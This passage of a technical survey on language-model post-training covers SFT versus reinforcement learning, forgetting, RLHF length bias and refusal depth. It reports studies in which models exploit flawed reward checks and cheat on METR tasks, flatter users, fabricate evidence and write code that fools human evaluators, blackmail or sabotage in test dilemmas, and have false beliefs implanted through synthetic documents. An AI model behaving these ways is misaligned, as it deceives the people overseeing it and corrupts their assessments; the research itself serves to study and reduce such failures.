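In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some earlier studies may have stopped SFT too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written solutions from a larger model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but it improved little on some other tests and got worse on others. Over eight passes, its scores on programming, science and following instructions first fell and then rose above where they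 had started.

Repetition itself seemed to help. With the number of updates and the batch size held fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. This improvement was on a subject outside the training data, even though repeating examples usually leads to memorisation. Training for 16 passes at a constant high learning rate eventually damaged performance in most areas.

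The content of the examples also mattered, as the scores for the same model show.

| Training examples | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, final explanation only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Short solutions by people | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
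| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown involves only simple arithmetic, yet training on it helped with science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits such as checking a result and going back after a dead end. These habits seem to require a capable model. A model in the same family with 1.7 billion weights gained almost nothing from the mathematics examples and kept writing very long answers.

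Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-weight model with GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but the total computation differed, and they don't claim that SFT is better in general.

### Counting the attempts

Comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT often give SFT much less text to learn from. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mathematics problems with each method. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised the model's average on twelve tests of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse.

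They then built larger SFT datasets. One had as many correct attempts at each problem as the reinforcement learning run, about 39,000 in total, and raised SFT to slightly below reinforcement learning. Another added about 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers to match the run's total number of attempts, and SFT then did about as well as reinforcement learning. At this larger size, a mixture of 90% attempts from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, did better than reinforcement learning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half, and it roughly tied with reinforcement learning, 42.6 to 42.5.

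SFT makes every example more likely, so Hou and colleagues trained the model to reproduce 98,000 answers they knew were wrong. They suggest that many of these still contain correct intermediate steps. They also used another model to label the solution methods and found that larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on more data used these rare methods more often in other subjects, though this doesn't show that the methods caused the higher scores.

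Some of the scores probably reflect the format of the answers as well as the reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the model scored 9.2% originally, 45.7% after reinforcement learning, and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed in many cases to find an answer in the expected format.

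The result still undermines the claim that SFT can only memorise. But the best datasets for Qwen2.5-7B consisted mostly of text from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so they don't show that a developer could have skipped that stage.

### Keeping earlier abilities

Despite these challenges, it still seems that reinforcement learning tends to disturb earlier abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reported that SFT causes more forgetting on earlier tasks and moves the model's outputs further from those of the original model. They attribute the smaller shift under reinforcement learning to training on the model's own attempts.

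A standard measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 20% of the time and by a rare one 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. If training removes the failures and keeps the two methods in proportion, $D = -\ln 0.22 \approx 1.5$, which is the smallest shift that makes every answer right. Suppose instead that training uses example answers with wording that the model would produce once in 10,000 attempts. Switching entirely to that wording gives $D = \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$, even though the answers are no better.

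The shift depends on whose text the model learns from, so SFT on a model's own correct attempts could also keep it small. Consistent with this, Hou and colleagues found that, with one solution per problem, data from the model trained by reinforcement learning worked better on general reasoning than data from the stronger Qwen3-14B. Many developers add a penalty on $D$ to the reward, but Hou and colleagues did not, so the penalty can't explain the small shift in their run.

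In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on the same mathematics problems, using either SFT or reinforcement learning, and found clear forgetting after SFT. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on common-sense questions before this training, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after reinforcement learning. A smaller model's score on science questions fell from 78.5% to 51.8% with SFT and rose to 89.5% with reinforcement learning.

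Ren and colleagues' long SFT runs show that such losses are not inevitable, because most general abilities recovered and improved, although the models' refusal of harmful requests did not. After training on long mathematical reasoning, 67.3% of the 14-billion-weight model's responses to such requests contained attempts to justify helping, compared with 6.3% before. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems with only the final explanations. The long reasoning therefore seems to have caused much of the change, even though none of the examples concerned harmful requests.

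### How the two methods change a model's features

Shi and colleagues also compared what the two methods do to a model's internal activity. They used a sparse crosscoder, which is similar to the sparse autoencoder in the Gemma experiment but describes two models with one shared list of features. Each feature has one set of weights for rebuilding the original model's activations and another for the fine-tuned model's. If the sizes of these sets are $w_{\text{old}}$ and $w_{\text{new}}$, the feature's score is

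$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}} + w_{\text{new}}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a score near 1 means the feature is almost unique to the fine-tuned model. Most features scored around 0.5 with either method. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and some near zero, while reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme. A single crosscoder for all three models gave similar results.

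This is consistent with less forgetting under reinforcement learning. But the SFT examples came from another model, so some of the new features may reflect that model's writing style rather than the training method. Repeating the comparison with SFT on the trained model's own attempts would help separate these two causes.

Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 most distinctive features through training. With SFT these mostly stayed the same, while with reinforcement learning they kept changing until near the end. They infer that reinforcement learning reorganises features for longer. A simpler explanation may be that when few features are distinctive, tiny differences determine which ones make the top 50. The comparison also relies on a separate crosscoder for each stage of training, and Shi and colleagues warn that separately trained crosscoders may find different features.

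They then looked for features that help with tasks outside mathematics. They chose questions that the original model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right, and looked for features that were more active in the second model across five tests. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero in the model trained by reinforcement learning made it miss 14% to 46% of the chosen questions. Setting them to a high value in the original model made it answer 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions correctly.

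These interventions show that the features influence the answers. They are weaker evidence that the features control generalisation, because on the chosen questions the first change could only lower the score and the second could only raise it. The questions were also multiple choice, so a disruption that made the original model choose at random among four options would correct 25% of its errors. Four of the ten reported gains are below that. Shi and colleagues found effects in the same directions on two further tests. A stricter test would change the same number of randomly chosen features and include questions that the original model already got right.

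### New skills or better first answers

A model's answers may improve in many subjects without the model having learned a new skill. Yue, Chen and colleagues argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that RLVR makes correct solutions more likely without extending the range of problems a model can solve.

One way to examine this is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, it will usually fail on its first attempt, but the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

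$$1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Reinforcement learning might raise a model's success rate on the first attempt from 2% to 90%. This is very useful in practice, but the model could already produce the solution before this training.

The policy gradient can even make some correct methods rarer. The model in our example uses a common correct method 20% of the time and a rare one 2% of the time, and fails otherwise. If an adjustable score sets the probability of each outcome, the gradient for the score of a correct method with probability $p$ is $p(1-J)$, where $J$ is the total chance of success. At first, this gradient is ten times as large for the common method as for the rare one. By the time the failure rate has fallen to 1%, the common method accounts for about 98% of attempts, and the rare one has fallen from 2% to about 0.6%. If this change carried over to a problem that only the rare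 method could solve, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts would fall from 99.4% to less than 80%.

Hou and colleagues prove a more favourable result, in which reinforcement learning ends up using all correct methods equally. But their simplified model starts with no preference among the methods.

Repeated attempts can also make the original model look more capable than it is. If it guesses an answer correctly one time in a hundred, 256 attempts will include at least one correct guess 92% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By that standard, they found that RLVR can extend a model's reasoning ability. *ProRL* (2025) reports that prolonged training can uncover strategies the original model could not find.

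Reinforcement learning has the most difficulty with problems that the original model never solves, because a problem gives no gradient if all the model's attempts earn the same reward. The model can then improve only through partial credit, easier problems that need some of the same skills, or earlier training. Lin and colleagues' models hardly ever earned a reward at first, so they needed ten steps of SFT before reinforcement learning. Training an agent to predict the consequences of its actions may also help it get started.

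*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied how models learn new procedures through RLVR. The trained models could combine skills they had learned to solve problems, but remained weak on problems that needed a fundamentally different approach. Combining known steps in a new way is arguably a new skill, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as new.

It is also hard to show that a model never solves a problem, because a model with a 1% success rate would still fail 256 times in a row about 8% of the time.

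Other researchers have improved models' reasoning scores with random rewards, under some conditions. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so these gains probably come from abilities or habits that the models already had. A study that claims training taught a model a new skill should therefore include a comparison with random rewards.

### When the check is wrong

A model can also earn a reward without doing what the developer wanted. This is another form of the shortcut problem, because a flawed check may reward answers that exploit the flaw as well as real solutions.

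Suppose a model exploits such a flaw with probability $q$ and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass with probability $c$. The slope is again $q(1-q)(1-c)$, but training now makes the exploit more likely. For a given $q$, the slope is steeper on harder tasks, since $1-c$ is 0.1 when honest attempts pass 90% of the time and 0.95 when they pass 5% of the time. A model that solves most of its training problems honestly may therefore still learn to exploit the check on the rest.

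In the card game, the checker rules some of this out. It gives the full reward for an equation that equals 24 only if the equation uses the given cards, and it penalises the use of other numbers. Without that condition, a model could give the same equation for every hand. For larger tasks, such as writing software, it is much harder to list everything a correct result requires. Scores from a model trained to predict human preferences can also be wrong.

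In supervised learning, the available shortcuts depend on a fixed set of examples, but in reinforcement learning the model produces new attempts throughout training, so it can come across flaws in the checks that nobody knew about. Once an exploit earns a reward, training makes it more common. Better checks create cases in which the shortcut fails, as photographs of cows on sand do for a classifier that relies on grass to recognise cows.

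Exploits also make a model's abilities harder to measure. METR, which tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that the estimate depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. If those attempts count as successes, the test measures how well the model passes the check, but counting them as failures may miss tasks the model could have completed honestly. The result doesn't show which stage of training led to the cheating.

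## Reinforcement learning from human approval

No program can check whether advice is wise or an explanation is clear. For such tasks, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model's answers according to a prediction of what people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they train the language model on its own answers, with the reward model's score as the reward. Lambert describes this stage as mostly changing the style of answers, and warns that the score is at best a proxy for what developers want.

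### From comparisons to a score

The reward model gives each answer a score $r$. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first of two answers is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 1 point, its chance is 73%. Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. This is the same loss as in the cow and camel example, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. If the answers people prefer are usually both longer and more accurate, the reward model can fit much of the data by scoring length.

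Suppose people choose the longer of two equally correct answers 62% of the time. The reward model can match this by adding 0.5 to the longer answer's score, because $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$. The next stage turns this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the best possible result of such training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

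where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the original model wrote long and short answers equally often, the share of long ones becomes 62% with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 4$ and over 99% with $\beta = 10$.

Length can also outweigh quality. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each extra page earns 0.5, a wrong answer with three extra pages scores half a point more than a short correct one.

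Adding words is also usually easier than solving a harder problem. If a model makes eight equally good attempts at a question, four long and four short, a reward based only on correctness is the same for all eight, so the model learns nothing from them. With the length bonus, GRPO gives the long attempts an advantage of $+1$ and the short ones $-1$. Even a bonus of 0.05 would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

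### Length in recent models

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on a preference reward with ordinary GRPO increased its average answer on a set of difficult chat questions from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. A method that rescaled the reward to discourage needless length raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 and left the average answer at 1,178 tokens, so the model didn't need longer answers to improve. But a language model judges this benchmark, and some of the gain may come from preferences it shares with the reward model.

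The developer of MiniMax-M1 had the same problem when it used language models as judges. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the judges preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections that looked adequate before training often failed once training began, so the developer monitored length throughout and recalibrated the judges when answers started to get longer. Reward models that score individual steps of reasoning can also favour length. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which these models gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

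*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models and found correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between answer length and score. Part of this correlation may be justified, since longer answers can be more complete. In mathematics, however, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer answers, even among only the preferred answers from each pair.

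Penalising length directly can create new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every hundred tokens. With the penalty, the model gave shorter answers but expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

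Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from one flaw in the reward to another. Part of it may have a simpler explanation, which is that a very short answer leaves little room for doubts or working something out. Either way, a developer who looked only at length would have counted the penalty as a success.

The researchers also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. Training produces new kinds of answer, and the reward model may misjudge those while ranking the old ones well. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend optimising at least two models against the corrected reward and measuring changes in the answers' length, confidence and agreement with the user.

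### Agreeing with the user

People may also reward agreement for the wrong reasons. A sycophantic model endorses a user's view even when the view is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which some forms of sycophancy grew stronger after preference training and tended to increase with model size. Most of that evidence is observational, and it often does not show whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or their interaction is responsible.

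Their theory separates the steps. Let $p$ be the original model's chance of agreeing with a false claim. Training changes that chance by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the average over answers that correct the user, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Suppose agreement adds 0.5 to the score and the answers are otherwise equal.

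| Original chance of agreeing | After training, $\beta = 1$ | After training, $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% |

A model that almost always corrects the user gives few sycophantic answers for training to strengthen, so the factor $p(1-p)$ is small. This suggests that solid knowledge offers some protection against a biased reward.

Under strong optimisation, the average reward for agreement doesn't determine whether agreement becomes more common. Suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score $-1$ and the tenth is unusually charming and scores 3. Agreeing answers then average $-0.6$, and gentle training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes agreement slightly rarer. With $\beta = 1$, the charming answers gain enough probability to make agreement more common overall. A developer could therefore see no sycophancy problem in a short trial run,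 even though the same reward causes one later.

In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested. Their remedy subtracts just enough reward for agreement to keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. They prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible. The proof doesn't rule out that training will instead strengthen some other feature people like, as may have happened under the length penalty.

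### Convincing the evaluators

People can be wrong about correctness as well as style. In the main experiment on this question, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained two models with about seven billion weights each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

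For the questions, the researchers tried a general reward model, trained on people's choices between chatbots, and one trained on judgements of similar arguments. For programs, they based the reward on an automatic check with the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests. The last column covers only problems that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

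| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved. With the specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

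After RLHF, the question-answering model's fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programming model's code was harder to read, and it passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before RLHF.

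A control experiment supports Wen and colleagues' explanation. When they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled evaluators far less often. So the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. A probe that had detected deliberately planted faults in another model did little better than chance on these models' errors. The models are old and small, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have done much better, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

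### How far into an answer refusal training reaches

Developers also use SFT and preference training to make models refuse harmful requests. Refusals usually start in one of a few ways. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested a chat version of Llama 2 on 330 harmful instructions, and it began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They asked whether training had changed anything beyond these openings.

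The chance of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is the product

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_2, h_3, \dots \mid x, h_1).$$

Lowering the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 makes the whole answer 500 times less likely, even if the second factor stays the same. To find where safety training had changed the model's predictions, the researchers took existing harmful answers and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and safety-trained models' predictions at each token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

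Pretraining had already taught the models how to continue a refusal. When the researchers started the original Llama 2's answers with a refusal phrase, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Later training therefore only had to make the models likely to start with such a phrase.

Qi and colleagues explain why the usual methods stop there. People writing example answers for SFT don't naturally write ones that begin to help with something harmful and then refuse. In RLHF, once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. As with gradient starvation, the easy solution removes the training signal for a more thorough one.

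They then fine-tuned the model on 256 recovery examples, in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. The divergence rose at later positions too, and harmful answers became much rarer under all three kinds of inference-time attack they tested. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later fine-tuning could still weaken the refusals.

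*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. It compares training in planned stages with ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Across three models, suppression at positions 20 to 100 averaged 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO therefore had some effect deep into the answer, perhaps because the rejected answers provide a training signal at every position.

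A model's activations can also contain information that its output does not show. For *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the markers that normally open a model's turn at later points in an answer and read the activations there. They reported that a linear probe could separate harmful from harmless answers more easily as the answer went on. The ordinary tokens of the answer gave a much weaker signal. The models therefore encoded whether an answer was harmful, but did not always use this information to stop.

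### How deeply a trained-in belief goes

Developers may want to change what a model treats as true, as well as which requests it refuses. In both cases, the model may learn only to repeat the right words. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts and tested whether a model applied the fact to related questions, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for true statements. They call this combination of behaviour and internal encoding "belief".

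They compared three methods on Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 false facts. The first was prompting, for which they chose the most effective of 20 persuasive instructions. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights to replace one association with another. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model with the pretraining loss on 40,000 varied documents, such as articles and textbook passages, written as if the false fact were true. These documents are mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

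One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. In related questions, the researchers asked the model to write software for an oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. Models that got the fact from a prompt or from documents usually gave answers consistent with it. Editing the model often changed one statement without changing what followed from it.

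Only training on documents produced beliefs that held up well under challenge. The researchers told models that they had just learned something false, asked them to find the errors in a text, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false belief, while most models trained on documents kept it. Letting a trained Qwen3 model reason for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reject a false belief, since it may start reasoning from that belief.

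Belief in very implausible facts remained fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The belief therefore showed up in only one of the two behavioural tests.

Ordinary truth probes classified most false facts implanted through prompts and documents as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true facts implanted in the same way. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted through documents. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a falsehood, because synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may be detecting a trace of this.

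The variety of the documents was an important reason for the broad effects. Training on paraphrases of one description generalised less well, probably because a model can reproduce paraphrases by storing a few associations, while varied documents require it to use the fact in many contexts.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a compromise, in which a model learns from documents to accept any facts in a special part of its prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the resulting beliefs gave way more easily in longer arguments than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

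### Approved answers and the reasons behind them

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares training on approved behaviour with training on the reasons for it. Anthropic tested its own Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Nobody outside the company seems to have repeated these tests.

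The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas, keeping only responses in which the model declined the unethical option. They then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged careful ethical thinking, and removed the instructions before training. The model again declined every time, but it more often explained its values. In a third dataset, users described their own ethical problems and the model, which faced no dilemma itself, gave them considered advice.

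| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Approved actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Approved actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data differed most from the test, but it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways, so this second comparison is weaker evidence.

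The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, even though the first drafts also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. So the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Training on the same answers with only the explanations deleted would be a cleaner test. The "reasoning" in these answers is the explanation that users see, so the results don't show that the model decides for the reasons it gives.

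Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in one comparison, although the stories weren't about blackmail. For teaching the constitution's content, documents worked better than the same material rewritten as conversations, which agrees with Slocum and colleagues' results. The documents' advantage was less clear on open-ended questions about values.

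Some of what Claude had learned was tied to its name. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a different name. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" A model can thus use a name as a shortcut, much as an image classifier can use a grassy background to recognise cows.

In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which also improved the model's behaviour. Variety helped at this stage too. When descriptions of software tools and more complex instructions were added to the training conversations, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its rewards if the training tasks encouraged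 it.
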